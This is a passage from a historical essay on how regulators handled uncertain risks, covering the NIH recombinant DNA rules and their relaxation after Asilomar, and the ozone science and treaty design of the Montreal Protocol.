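Some of the most useful evidence came from research unrelated to safety. Biologists discovered that animal and plant genes often contain stretches called introns, which the cell must cut out of the gene's RNA copy before it can make the protein. Bacteria do not normally do this, so a random animal gene is unlikely to work in them. That weakened the case for the strict rules on shotgun experiments. Biologists learned about introns partly by cloning genes, which a complete ban on recombinant DNA would have prevented.

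The evidence also had gaps. Stuart Levy of Tufts University found that supposedly disabled strains survived in human volunteers at higher levels than expected. Nearly all the research concerned *E. coli*, and the Office of Technology Assessment warned that other hosts, such as yeast, might need separate assessments. NIH had no formal programme of risk assessment until 1979, although the advisory committee's original charter had called for one. Until then it relied on individual contracts, conferences and incidental findings from other research.

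### From general rules to wide exemptions

The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the advisory committee, thinks the main fault of the 1976 rules may have been the lack of a clear procedure for changing them, rather than their strictness. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir of the controversy, he suggests that proposals to revise the rules could look like violations. The first revision took another year and a half after the Falmouth meeting and involved two rounds of public comment and a hearing.

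It also created the missing procedure for changing the rules. Anyone could propose a change, which NIH published at least 30 days before the committee discussed it in open session. The official in charge then decided, and could approve only changes that posed "no significant risk to health or the environment". People who wanted a rule relaxed therefore still had to make the case that this was safe, but they no longer had to reopen the whole document. NIH then amended the rules about every three months.

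| Revision | Main change |
|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, and the first complete exemptions |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many K-12 experiments, with notice only to the university's own committee |
| November 1980 | No federal registration or review where the rules already specified the containment, which covered about 97 per cent of permitted experiments |
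| July 1981 | Exemption for research with K-12 and a few other hosts |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funds, with prior review for certain experiments |

Even before the July 1981 exemption, researchers could do about 85 per cent of permitted experiments at the lowest levels of containment. The exemption then took most of the field outside the rules, because about 80 per cent of all studies used K-12 as the host (Johnson, 1982, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*).

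Some scientists wanted to relax the rules further. In April 1981 the committee considered a proposal from Allan Campbell and David Baltimore, an Asilomar organiser, to turn the rules into a voluntary code without penalties. After months of redrafting, it voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 for a version by Susan Gottesman that kept them compulsory. Prior review still had some value. One earlier application did not mention that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent nerve poison. A committee member who knew the species pointed this out, and the committee rejected the application.

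### Breaches and evasion

The best-known breach took place at the University of California, San Francisco. Cook-Deegan recounts in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that Axel Ullrich cloned the rat insulin gene there in early 1977 using a plasmid called pBR322. The NIH committee had approved pBR322 in January, but the rules also required the director to certify it, and he had not yet done so. Ullrich and his colleagues learned of the mistake on 1 March. He destroyed the bacteria on 19 March and cloned the gene again after NIH certified a different plasmid on 18 April. The laboratory heads announced the cloning on 23 May without mentioning the breach.

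That left only five weeks for the second attempt. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that by October, scientists in the field were asking how the group had worked so fast under the rules when a Harvard group was taking much longer on similar experiments. Senators discussed the affair at hearings that November.

The breach probably endangered nobody. Cook-Deegan describes the plasmid Ullrich switched to as technically inferior and less safe than pBR322, which NIH certified in July, so for a few months obeying the rules meant using the worse plasmid. But certification was meant to stop laboratories from deciding for themselves what was safe, and a laboratory racing its rivals for a famous gene had a strong motive to judge its own work safe.

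By 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of three violations, none of which had threatened health or the environment. It could not tell whether scientists were obeying the rules or violations were going undetected. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 saw sloppy procedures and found that younger researchers thought it almost fashionable not to know the rules. In another case, however, a scientist's own graduate students seem to have been the first to raise questions.

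NIH could punish its grantees when it did learn of a serious violation. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA without authorisation on two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. An NIH inquiry found that he had violated the recombinant DNA rules and the regulations protecting human subjects. The penalties affected his existing grants and, for three years, his chances of getting new ones.

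NIH had no such power over companies. In May 1979 the advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support compulsory rules for institutions without NIH money, but the health secretary, Joseph Califano, chose a voluntary scheme. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because companies would get a stamp of approval from a body with no authority over them. By 1983, 51 companies had registered their safety committees with NIH. The companies had some reason to cooperate, since a court would probably treat the rules as the standard of care if an accident led to a lawsuit.

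Fredrickson reports that at the end of the Asilomar conference, a spokesman for the Soviet delegation said a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. By then the Soviet government was building a secret biological weapons programme, despite having signed the 1972 convention that banned such weapons. The programme came to include the genetic engineering of disease organisms. Western governments learned much of the detail from defectors after 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that Russia had inherited an illegal programme.

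Americans responsible for recombinant DNA policy had relied on the convention. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it must assume that the signatories had acted in good faith. In June 1982 the NIH committee considered adding a ban on using recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. According to Johnson, it decided against this because the convention was already broad enough. The wording was broad enough, but the convention did not provide for inspections. An NIH ban would have made little difference to the Soviet government, which was ready to break a treaty in secret and had nothing to fear from an American research agency.

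### Cambridge and Congress

Talbot says that the seven residents who studied the question during the Cambridge moratorium knew nothing about recombinant DNA beforehand. In January 1977 they recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH rules, with a few extra restrictions, and the city council agreed the next month. That they reached much the same conclusion as the experts is evidence against the fear that lay people would simply forbid what they did not understand. It does not prove that the experts were right, since the residents had learned the subject largely from expert witnesses.

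National politics was noisier. When the National Academy of Sciences held a public forum in March 1977, protesters sang "We shall not be cloned", and the mayor of Cambridge, Alfred Vellucci, came to complain that he had not been invited. Cook-Deegan recalls that people then assumed there would be a federal law and argued only about its contents. Proposals ranged from licensing researchers and laboratories to a total moratorium until someone had assessed the risks. One Senate bill and one House bill got through committee, but neither reached a floor vote. A more modest bill in 1980 would have required people not covered by the NIH rules to notify the government of their work, but Congress took no action on it either.

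The evidence on risk had changed while Congress was considering the bills. By October 1977, scientists who had called for the deferral in 1974 were opposing legislation, arguing that K-12 had turned out to be much safer than they had feared. The bills' failure made it easier to relax the rules later, because Congress would have found it harder than NIH to amend its rules every three months.

NIH gave the public a larger role in its oversight system. The advisory committee began with only scientists and added two lay members in 1976. After the 1978 revision it had 25 voting members, at least six of whom had knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes or the environment. Each university's safety committee had to include at least two members from outside the university. These members joined as the number of experiments requiring approval began to fall.

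### Costly, useful or too narrow

James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and voted against the Asilomar statement, came to see the moratorium as a mistake and the rules as an expensive defence against imaginary dangers. The restrictions did delay some research. While NIH banned cloning hepatitis B virus, two European groups gained about a year's head start, and some drug companies had to wait until they had built better containment facilities. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee together set the research back by two or three years at most.

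Paul Berg took a more favourable view, later arguing that scientists had won the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves. Walters agrees, and contrasts their openness with the reassurances people received about the blood supply early in the AIDS epidemic and about British beef during the mad cow crisis. Any trust they did win was slow to show. Fredrickson describes half a decade of recriminations and anxiety after the conference, including the fights in Cambridge and Congress. It is easier to show that the rules let researchers keep working while they waited for the Falmouth and polyoma results. The work they did under containment also helped to show that the containment was excessive.

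Sheldon Krimsky, a historian of the controversy, and Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of science, object that Asilomar's organisers concentrated on laboratory accidents and set aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. Hurlbut argues that this let scientists decide which dangers deserved attention and left the public to react afterwards. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts* made a similar complaint during the debate. It pointed out that researchers stood to gain publications, appointments and access to business, so their balance of benefit and risk differed from that of most working people.

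The history of the NIH committee supports part of this criticism. Its charter made it a technical body, and its job did not include deciding whether the research should take place at all. NIH acknowledged in 1978 that it had been dealing with safety and not with the possible future alteration of "higher forms of life, including man". The Office of Technology Assessment defended this focus on the grounds that the broader questions were perhaps premature, while scientists were already doing experiments that might hurt someone. It also noted that the federal government had never formally considered those questions.

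The narrow agenda probably made agreement at Asilomar easier. Molecular biologists could design a weaker bacterium overnight, but they had no comparable way to resolve a dispute about human genetic engineering. The agenda later widened. After a presidential commission reported on human gene transfer in November 1982, the NIH committee took on the review of proposed treatments, though its work still excluded weapons. Walters chaired the group that wrote the committee's guidance, and the first authorised experiment took place in 1990.

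In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary conference called "The Spirit of Asilomar and the Future of Biotechnology". The programme covered biological weapons, as well as artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and organisms intended for release outside the laboratory. One subject was mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. In December 2024 a group of scientists had warned that such bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and had urged others not to make them. Nobody yet knew how to make one, so this warning came at an even earlier stage of the technology than the 1974 letter did.

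### Whether a small risk makes the precaution a mistake

Fredrickson would not let anyone judging Asilomar mention that the feared hazards never appeared or that the research brought great benefits, because nobody at the conference knew either of these things. Munthe similarly holds that people should be able to defend a decision on the information they had when they made it. By that standard the moratorium was well justified. In 1974 the biologists saw a plausible way the research could cause serious harm and could not estimate its probability, and a pause would delay their work by months.

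It is a mistake to keep a precaution after tests have shown it to be unnecessary, so the later handling of the rules can be criticized without hindsight. NIH had the Falmouth conclusions in the summer of 1977, but the first general relaxation did not take effect until December 1978, and the exemption for E. coli K-12 not until July 1981. By the beginning of 1979, Maxine Singer, one of the earliest advocates of caution, was complaining that the rules were not loosening fast enough. Some of the delay was reasonable, since the polyoma results were not out until 1979 and Levy's findings gave reason to hesitate. But some of it came from having no procedure for revision, which NIH could have written in 1976, when it already expected its estimates to change.

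## What was known about ozone when CFCs were restricted, 1974 to 1988

Most of the results on recombinant DNA that came in after 1976 made the danger look smaller. Forecasts of the ozone damage from CFCs, by contrast, rose and then fell over ten years, and were close to their lowest when governments began working towards a treaty. Researchers then found severe ozone loss over Antarctica that nobody had forecast.

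### How one chlorine atom destroys thousands of ozone molecules

Molina and Rowland wanted to know where CFCs go after their release. Other scientists had found the two most common, CFC-11 and CFC-12, throughout the lower atmosphere in amounts that roughly matched total production to date, so evidently very little was removing them. Molina and Rowland checked the usual ways the lower atmosphere loses a gas and found none that worked quickly on CFCs. CFCs barely dissolve in water, so rain and the ocean take up little. They do not absorb the sunlight that reaches low altitudes, and they do not react with hydroxyl (OH), a reactive fragment of the water molecule that breaks down many other gases.

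That left the stratosphere. CFCs drift upwards over many years, and at 20 to 40 kilometres they meet ultraviolet light of wavelengths that never reach the ground. This light splits the molecules and frees chlorine atoms, which then take part in two reactions:

- Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
- ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃), leaving ordinary oxygen (O₂) and forming chlorine monoxide (ClO). When the chlorine monoxide reacts with a free oxygen atom, the two oxygen atoms form O₂ and the chlorine atom is released. Together, these reactions turn an ozone molecule and a free oxygen atom, which might have formed more ozone, into two molecules of ordinary oxygen. The chlorine atom is unchanged and can react again, so chemists call this a catalytic cycle. If the cycle repeats 10,000 times, as in an example published by the National Academies, a substance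 present at a few parts per billion can control the amount of another present at ten parts per million.

The cycle sometimes stops because a chlorine atom reacts with methane to form hydrogen chloride, which does not attack ozone. But hydroxyl can break up hydrogen chloride and release the chlorine. The damage therefore depends on how much of the chlorine is free at any moment, and that depends on the amount of hydroxyl, which Molina and Rowland knew only roughly.

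Rowland and Molina estimated that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the atmosphere. If industry kept releasing them at the same rate, concentrations would rise to 10 to 30 times the 1974 level. The CFCs would then produce chlorine atoms about as fast as a fleet of supersonic aircraft was expected to add nitrogen oxides. Scientists thought those nitrogen oxides would destroy 6 per cent of the ozone. Rowland and Molina's early forecast for CFCs was an eventual loss of 7 to 13 per cent.

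In their 1974 paper, Molina and Rowland warned of the long delay between emissions and damage. They had considered only reactions between gases. In a caveat that mattered later, they wrote that essentially nothing was known about how chlorine might react with solid or liquid particles in the stratosphere.

### Why the forecasts rose and fell

The US National Academy of Sciences published forecasts of the eventual ozone loss in 1976, 1979, 1982 and 1984. Congress created a steady demand for them in August 1977, when it amended the Clean Air Act to require the EPA and other agencies to report on the ozone layer every two years. The EPA commissioned the 1982 report, *Causes and Effects of Stratospheric Ozone Reduction*, from the National Research Council, the Academy's operating arm, to help meet this requirement, according to the report's preface. Ozone policy thus had a routine for taking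 in new evidence while NIH was still working out how to revise its rules.

| Academy report | Forecast of eventual ozone loss | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | About 7 per cent, with a range of 2 to 20 | |
| 1979 | 16.5 per cent | Laboratories found that a reaction producing hydroxyl was much faster than chemists had assumed |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 per cent | New measurements implied less hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere |
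| 1984 | 2 to 4 per cent | Further revisions to reaction rates |

Most of the changes in the forecast came from revised rates for reactions that make or remove hydroxyl. The more hydroxyl there is, the more chlorine is released from hydrogen chloride to destroy ozone again. When chemists measured the reaction of nitric oxide with HO₂, a relative of hydroxyl, they found that it made hydroxyl far faster than they had thought, and the forecast more than doubled. They later revised the rates of reactions that remove hydroxyl, and the forecast came down. Chemists still accepted the two reactions of 1974, but the forecast also depended on dozens of others, and a single laboratory measurement could shift it by several percentage points.

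The models were crude, and most treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column. According to a 1981 industry paper circulated by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), models that also distinguished between latitudes gave a smaller eventual loss of ozone, because sunlight broke up CFCs faster in those models.

Modellers also had to decide which other gases to include. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere and slows some of the reactions that destroy ozone. The European Commission's *Legal provisions of COM(1980)339* (1980) describes a British government report that emphasised such interactions, and concludes that they appreciably reduce the rate of ozone loss from CFCs. The industry paper reported calculations in which carbon dioxide, CFCs and aircraft together produced no significant change in ozone until after 2000. Reason's sceptical account, *The Hole Story* (1992), says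 that by 1984 the Academy thought total ozone might even increase. That is compatible with the Academy's forecast of a 2 to 4 per cent loss, which was for CFCs alone.

The predicted harm depended heavily on how much ozone would be lost. The Los Angeles Times (1986) cited a 1982 Academy prediction that every 1 per cent of ozone lost would cause 12,000 to 30,000 more cases of skin cancer. If the harm grew in proportion, a 16.5 per cent loss would cause roughly 200,000 to 500,000 extra cases, and a 3 per cent loss 36,000 to 90,000.

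The Academy's forecasts of ozone loss had fallen by three-quarters or more in the five years to 1984. That was a reasonable basis for concluding that the problem was shrinking, but estimates that had changed so much might easily rise again. The forecasts also assumed constant emissions, but CFC production was growing again by the mid-1980s. Michael Prather and two colleagues at Harvard calculated in 1984 that ozone could fall much faster if the amount of chlorine exceeded that of the nitrogen oxides that help to keep it inactive. Their result was at least as relevant as the Academy's figure to a government deciding whether to let production grow.

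No one could check the forecasts against measurements either. Resources' *Aerosol sprays timing the phaseout*, a contemporary account of the 1976 Academy report, explains that past emissions should already have destroyed about 0.5 per cent of the ozone, but that natural fluctuations of up to 5 per cent either way would hide a loss that small. Three groups of statisticians, at the University of Wisconsin, Princeton and the CFC manufacturer DuPont, later looked for a trend in ozone between 1970 and 1979. Their best estimates were that it had increased by 0.8, 1.7 and 1.0 per cent, but each increase was smaller than its margin of error.

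### The aerosol bans

American regulators acted on CFCs without any measured loss of ozone. A federal task force had concluded in 1975 that the chemicals were a legitimate cause for concern, and that it would seem necessary to restrict them unless new evidence removed that concern. In September 1976 the Academy agreed that some regulation was almost certain to be necessary eventually, but saw no need to hurry. It calculated that halving emissions in 1979 instead of 1977 would change the ozone loss at any later date by no more than one-sixth of 1 per cent. The delay might cause fewer than five extra deaths a year, more than a century later, but two more years of measurements would give policy makers a better forecast.

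Within about a month the agencies began announcing restrictions anyway. The Food and Drug Administration proposed to ban CFC propellants in hair sprays, deodorants and antiperspirants. The EPA said it would phase out non-essential uses under its control, mainly in pesticides. In November the Consumer Product Safety Commission agreed to develop a ban covering household cleaners and similar sprays. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, and Sweden, Canada and Norway adopted their own bans.

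Aerosols were an obvious first target for restrictions. Sprays for hair and personal care accounted for over half of worldwide CFC releases, according to Resources, and home refrigerators for less than 1 per cent. The alternatives to CFC sprays had drawbacks. Hydrocarbon propellants were cheaper but highly flammable, compressed gases lost pressure as the can emptied, and pumps could not produce such a fine spray. But people could accept a worse deodorant more easily than they could do without a refrigerator. Many had already given up CFC sprays, and the American market for them collapsed before the government regulated it. Worldwide use fell by about 15 per cent between 1974 and 1975, and all of that fall was in the United States.

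Most European governments and Japan had the same evidence but were more cautious about restricting CFCs. When the Academy raised its forecast of ozone depletion to 16.5 per cent in 1979, with half of it expected within thirty years, the British government report maintained that scientists understood the process too poorly for such figures to mean much (Jacobs, 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*). The British doubts were reasonable, since the Academy cut its forecast by about half three years later, but the forecast could also have been far too low. The European Community settled in 1980 for a 30 per cent cut in aerosol use and a limit on production capacity.

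These measures were partial, but they seem to have given countries more time to act. Mégie credits the early warnings with pausing the growth of emissions for about a decade. The countries that banned CFC aerosols acted on weaker evidence than negotiators had in 1987, and they did not wait for an international agreement.

### The Vienna Convention and the Antarctic hole

In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer. They promised to cooperate on research and monitoring and to exchange information, but did not agree to cut CFCs. The convention also gave UNEP authority to start negotiating a protocol with limits. At the time, the Academy's latest forecast of ozone loss was the lowest it had published and statisticians had found no downward trend in ozone, but governments could promise to study the problem without deciding whether it was serious.

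Two months later, in May, *Nature* published the paper by Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey. The Survey had been measuring ozone at Halley Bay since 1957 with an instrument that compares sunlight at wavelengths ozone absorbs strongly with sunlight at wavelengths it absorbs less. Ozone overhead is measured in Dobson units, and 300 units would form a layer three millimetres thick at sea-level pressure. Halley's October average fell from about 300 units in the 1960s to below 200 by 1984. Ozone still recovered as each spring went on, but the seasonal loss had become much worse since the late 1970s.

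The loss was far larger than the models had predicted. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, his testimony to the US Senate, the chief American negotiator recalls that the British group hesitated to publish such fantastic results (Benedick, 2005). American and Japanese satellites had been passing over the region, but their computers rejected readings that fell too far below the models' predictions. When NASA scientists went back to the satellite data, they found low ozone across the whole continent.

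The measurements also nearly ended. In a separate article, Benedick writes that the British government, which still opposed strong controls, stopped funding the Antarctic research in 1985. The US Chemical Manufacturers Association took over the funding. It also opposed controls, but its members wanted to know what to expect so that they could plan.

### Three explanations for the hole

Farman and his colleagues suspected chlorine from CFCs, which had been building up in the atmosphere as the ozone fell. But the reactions proposed in 1974 could not easily account for the hole. They destroy ozone mostly high in the stratosphere, where free oxygen atoms are plentiful, and the Antarctic ozone was disappearing lower down.

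In 1986 Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), and several colleagues proposed that the missing step took place on clouds. During the Antarctic winter a ring of strong winds isolates the air over the continent, which becomes cold enough for icy clouds to form in the stratosphere. Hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate, the two compounds that normally hold most of the chlorine in inactive form, react on the surface of the cloud particles and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into chlorine atoms. In 1987 Mario and Luisa Molina showed that chlorine monoxide could complete the cycle without free oxygen atoms. Two chlorine monoxide molecules join, and sunlight breaks up the pair and frees the chlorine. Mario Molina and Rowland had left out reactions of this kind in 1974 for lack of information.

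Other scientists thought CFCs played no part in the Antarctic ozone hole. Some meteorologists proposed that the circulation over Antarctica had changed, so that in spring ozone-poor air rose from below and pushed the richer air aside. Others attributed the hole to the sun, which had been unusually active around 1980. Solar activity can create nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, and if these sank into the polar stratosphere, they would destroy ozone there. If this was the cause, the hole should shrink on its own as the sun became less active.

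The theories implied different mixtures of gases inside the hole, so researchers could test them by sampling the air. Solomon led an expedition to McMurdo Station in 1986 that found signs of abnormal chlorine chemistry and little nitrogen dioxide. But the team had to observe the stratosphere from the ground, and researchers who attributed the hole to a change in circulation were not convinced. In August and September 1987, a much larger expedition flew a DC-8 fitted out as a laboratory and a converted U-2 spy plane into the hole from Punta Arenas in Chile.

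| Explanation | What the air in the hole should contain | What the aircraft found |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine released on polar clouds | A great deal of chlorine monoxide | Around a hundred times the normal amount |
| Air rising from below | Plenty of nitrous oxide and other gases from the lower atmosphere | Very little nitrous oxide, which indicated that the air had been sinking |
| Nitrogen oxides created by the sun | High levels of nitrogen oxides | Low levels |

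The clearest evidence came from the U-2's measurements of chlorine monoxide and ozone. In August the plane found high chlorine monoxide inside the ring of winds, but much of the ozone remained. By mid-September ozone had fallen sharply, and it dropped wherever chlorine monoxide rose along the flight path. The circulation still mattered because it kept the air cold and isolated, but it could not explain this pattern without chlorine.

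One of the flights that recorded the pattern took place on 16 September 1987, the day governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Benedick says that the expedition announced its preliminary results about two weeks later, including high levels of chlorine and the worst seasonal loss of ozone yet. The negotiators may have heard about the flights informally, but they signed the treaty before anyone had published a finding that CFCs had caused the hole.

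### The Ozone Trends Panel

In March 1988, NASA and NOAA released the findings of the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists. The panel had reviewed the Antarctic expedition's results and re-examined the older ground and satellite measurements. It corrected the ground records for changes in the instruments and looked at different latitudes and times of year separately, because a loss confined to one season could disappear in an annual average.

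In 1988 the Ozone Trends Panel concluded that ozone over a broad band of the northern hemisphere, covering most of North America, Europe and the Soviet Union, had fallen by about 1.7 to 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986, after allowing for natural cycles. In winter the loss reached 6 per cent in places. According to Benedick, when the Montreal Protocol was being negotiated, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss at these latitudes, and the models had predicted none for at least another twenty years at existing emissions.

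The panel held man-made chlorine mainly responsible for the ozone loss over Antarctica, and thought CFCs might explain the northern losses wholly or in part. Benedick's statement that it implicated CFCs and halons "beyond dispute" is therefore right about Antarctica but too strong for the north.

The panel's findings also made the earlier forecasts of ozone loss look too low. The modellers had left out reactions on cloud particles, so they had missed the hole, and ozone over populated areas was falling sooner than they had expected. The downward revisions between 1979 and 1984 had been reasonable corrections to the chemistry in the models, but they could not account for a process the models left out. Benedick reports that chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural level of 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 before anyone saw an effect. It was now at 3, and even holding it there would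 make the hole permanent.

Benedick gives March 1988 as the date of proof that CFCs caused the ozone hole, and Morris gives a date some months later. The proof could also be dated to the autumn of 1987, when the aircraft results were announced. All three dates fall after the signing of the Montreal Protocol.

### Did the hole drive the negotiations?

Many accounts say the ozone hole led to the treaty. Burgess (2015), in *Benchmarks*, writes that international efforts to regulate CFCs made little headway until the hole was discovered, after which world leaders and scientists "sprang into action". The timing fits this account. UNEP brought together experts from 32 countries in March 1977 to plan research on the ozone layer, but eight years later governments had still not agreed on any limits. They agreed on limits within two and a half years of the *Nature* paper.

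Benedick disagrees. He says most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly during the talks, because it did not fit the models and might have had a natural cause. In his view, the negotiators were guarding against a future danger they knew about from theory, not reacting to harm that had already happened. Earlier events give him some support. Finland, Norway and Sweden had proposed a worldwide phase-out of CFC aerosols in 1983, and the Vienna Convention had provided for a protocol when only a small circle knew about the hole.

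Robert Reinstein, a trade official who negotiated the treaty's control article for the United States, remembers it differently. In an oral history published by ADST, an American organisation that records diplomats' recollections, he calls the discovery "one of the big events affecting the negotiations" and says the Nordic countries and New Zealand were particularly worried because ozone loss was greatest near the poles. Reinstein attended the talks from April 1987, so his evidence carries weight, but he may have mixed in things he learned later. For instance, he mentions similar losses at the North Pole, where scientists observed substantial destruction only in the cold winters of the 1990s. Benedick's account has its own bias, because the treaty he negotiated looks more far-sighted if its negotiators acted on theory alone.

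The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Benedick is describing what counted as a scientific argument in the negotiations, and the hole was a poor argument for any particular cut while nobody could model it or agree on its cause. But it could still frighten ministers and voters, who did not need to know the cause to see that ozone could vanish much faster than experts had believed. Benedick himself calls the hole alarming. The discovery probably made governments more willing to reach an agreement but did little to determine the size of the cuts.

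The sequence of events cannot show how much the discovery of the ozone hole affected the treaty talks, because other influences changed in the same period. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, came out in favour of an international limit in 1986, and the American government began to press for deep cuts. Governments strengthened the treaty rapidly once scientists had established what caused the hole, which suggests that knowing the cause persuaded some who had not been persuaded by the discovery alone.

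### What was still unsettled on 16 September 1987

How CFCs could destroy ozone was the best established part of the science. Chemists had measured the two main reactions in the laboratory and had detected chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. They still disagreed about whether chlorine had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and that question remained open, at least publicly, until the expedition reported.

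Scientists had observed a loss of ozone only over Antarctica, and they had not agreed on its cause. They had found no clear decline over the places where most people live. They also had not measured any increase in the ultraviolet radiation reaching the ground, which was the reason for worrying about ozone. According to Benedick, the few measurements available showed a decrease in this radiation.

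Scientists were least certain about the size of the harm. The Academy's forecasts of ozone loss, all made within a decade, had ranged from 2 to 16.5 per cent. The Antarctic ozone hole showed that the models were missing something important, but not how much it mattered elsewhere.

Negotiators knew they had to cut CFC emissions but did not know by how much. Mégie later calculated that halving emissions would only slow the build-up of chlorine, and that governments would have had to cut production by four-fifths to stop it.

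## How the Montreal Protocol set limits that could be tightened

The governments that met in Montreal did not know how far they needed to cut CFCs, so they agreed on a moderate cut and wrote rules for changing it later. In the preamble they promised precautionary measures, with the "ultimate objective" of eliminating ozone-depleting chemicals as scientific knowledge developed. But in the original text, which HMSO published for the British government as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), they set dates and percentages only for the first steps.

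### A freeze and two cuts

The treaty covered five CFCs and three halons. Each country's limits were percentages of its own 1986 level.

| Starting date | CFCs | Halons |
|---|---|---|
| July 1989 | 100 per cent of the 1986 level | No limit |
| January 1992 | 100 per cent | 100 per cent |
| July 1993 | 80 per cent | 100 per cent |
| July 1998 | 50 per cent | 100 per cent |

The voting rules made it somewhat easier to tighten the limits than to cancel the last scheduled cut. Governments could cancel that cut if the science turned out to be reassuring, but it would take effect automatically unless two-thirds of the parties voting, with at least two-thirds of the parties' total CFC consumption, decided otherwise. Countries with just over a third of consumption could therefore keep it in place. Further reductions also needed two-thirds of the parties, but these had to represent only half of consumption.

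The limits applied to both production and consumption. Nobody could measure the gas leaking from millions of refrigerators, but a small number of chemical companies made it, and customs officers could record what crossed a border. The treaty therefore defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports, and production as the amount made minus any amount destroyed by a method the parties had approved. Under this definition, a country consumes a tonne of CFC in the year someone makes or imports it, even if the gas then stays in a refrigerator for twenty years. Gas that arrives inside a finished refrigerator does not count as an import.

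The treaty let a country exceed its production limit by 10 per cent of its 1986 level, rising to 15 per cent at the last stage, to supply developing countries or to take over another country's output when a plant closed. The Soviet Union was building CFC factories under a five-year plan, and the treaty let it add their output to its 1986 baseline if it finished them by the end of 1990 and kept consumption below half a kilogram per person. Members of the European Community could meet their consumption limits jointly.

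### Weighting the chemicals

A tonne of one chemical may do far more damage than a tonne of another, so the treaty assigns each an ozone-depletion potential, or ODP. This is the amount of ozone a chemical destroys relative to the same mass of CFC-11, which has an ODP of 1. The 1987 treaty put CFC-113 at 0.8 and halon-1301 at 10. A country multiplies its tonnage of each chemical by the chemical's ODP, then adds up the results separately for CFCs and halons.

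Suppose a country made 8,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in 1986, imported 1,000 and exported 3,000, so its consumption was 6,000 tonnes. It made no CFC-113 but imported 5,000 tonnes, mostly for cleaning circuit boards. It also imported 200 tonnes of halon-1301 for fire-extinguishing systems.

| Chemical | Consumption in tonnes | ODP | Weighted tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 6,000 | 1.0 | 6,000 |
| CFC-113 | 5,000 | 0.8 | 4,000 |
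| Both CFCs | | | 10,000 |
| Halon-1301 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |

From July 1993 this country may consume only 8,000 weighted tonnes of CFCs, so it must cut 2,000. It could do this by using 2,000 tonnes less CFC-11, 2,500 tonnes less CFC-113, or a mix of the two. If industry can replace CFC-11 for $3 a kilogram and CFC-113 for $2, cutting only CFC-113 is cheapest, at $5 million. Had the treaty required a 20 per cent cut in each chemical, the country would have had to replace 1,200 tonnes of CFC-11 and 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113, which would have cost $5.6 million for the same effect on ozone.

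The weights can change which option is cheapest. If replacing CFC-113 cost $2.60 a kilogram, it would still cost less per kilogram than replacing CFC-11, but more for the same result. The country would need to replace 2,500 tonnes of CFC-113, for $6.5 million, to match the effect of replacing 2,000 tonnes of CFC-11 for $6 million.

Negotiators could set the total without knowing any of these costs. Each government could then let manufacturers, who knew their own processes, find the uses that were easiest to give up. This flexibility shrinks as the limits tighten. By July 1998 the country must be down to 5,000 weighted tonnes, and even if it gave up CFC-113 entirely, it would still have to cut CFC-11 by 1,000 tonnes.

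Putting halons in a separate group prevented countries from trading them against CFCs. In a single group, the country in the example would have had a baseline of 12,000 weighted tonnes and a first cut of 2,400, and it could have made five-sixths of that cut by giving up 200 tonnes of halon. If the ODP of halon-1301 were really 5, giving up the halon would have protected only half as much ozone as calculated. The ODPs were estimates, and in 1987 governments had not settled on one for halon-2402. Separate groups limited the damage a wrong estimate could do, and the parties could revise the ODPs later. The separation also let governments set a gentler limit for halons, which were hard to replace in some kinds of fire protection.

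### Bringing countries in and keeping them in

A country that restricts its own CFCs has reason to worry about holdouts, which decline a restriction others accept and may profit from doing so. One way the treaty dealt with this was to take effect only after at least eleven countries or regional organisations, responsible for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986, had ratified it. No government would therefore have to cut until most of the market was under the same rules. The treaty met this condition in time to take effect on 1 January 1989. Governments had agreed on the limits without proof, but none became legally bound by them until after the Ozone Trends Panel had reported such proof. Mexico was the first to ratify, at the end of March 1988, about two weeks after the panel's report.

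Under Article 4, parties also had to restrict trade with countries outside the treaty:

- Within a year of the treaty's start, they had to ban imports of CFCs and halons from non-parties.
- From 1993 they could no longer subtract exports to non-parties when calculating their own consumption, and developing countries in the treaty could not export to non-parties at all.
- Within three years they had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and then ban imports of these from non-parties. A party could opt out by objecting to the list.
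- Within five years they had to decide whether they could also restrict products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC-113.

Without these trade rules, a chemical company could have moved its factory to a country outside the treaty and sold CFCs back to countries inside it. A country that stayed out also lost customers and suppliers each time another joined. The import bans penalised the use of ozone-depleting chemicals more than the refusal to sign, because a non-party could escape them by submitting its data and showing a meeting of the parties that it fully complied with the limits.

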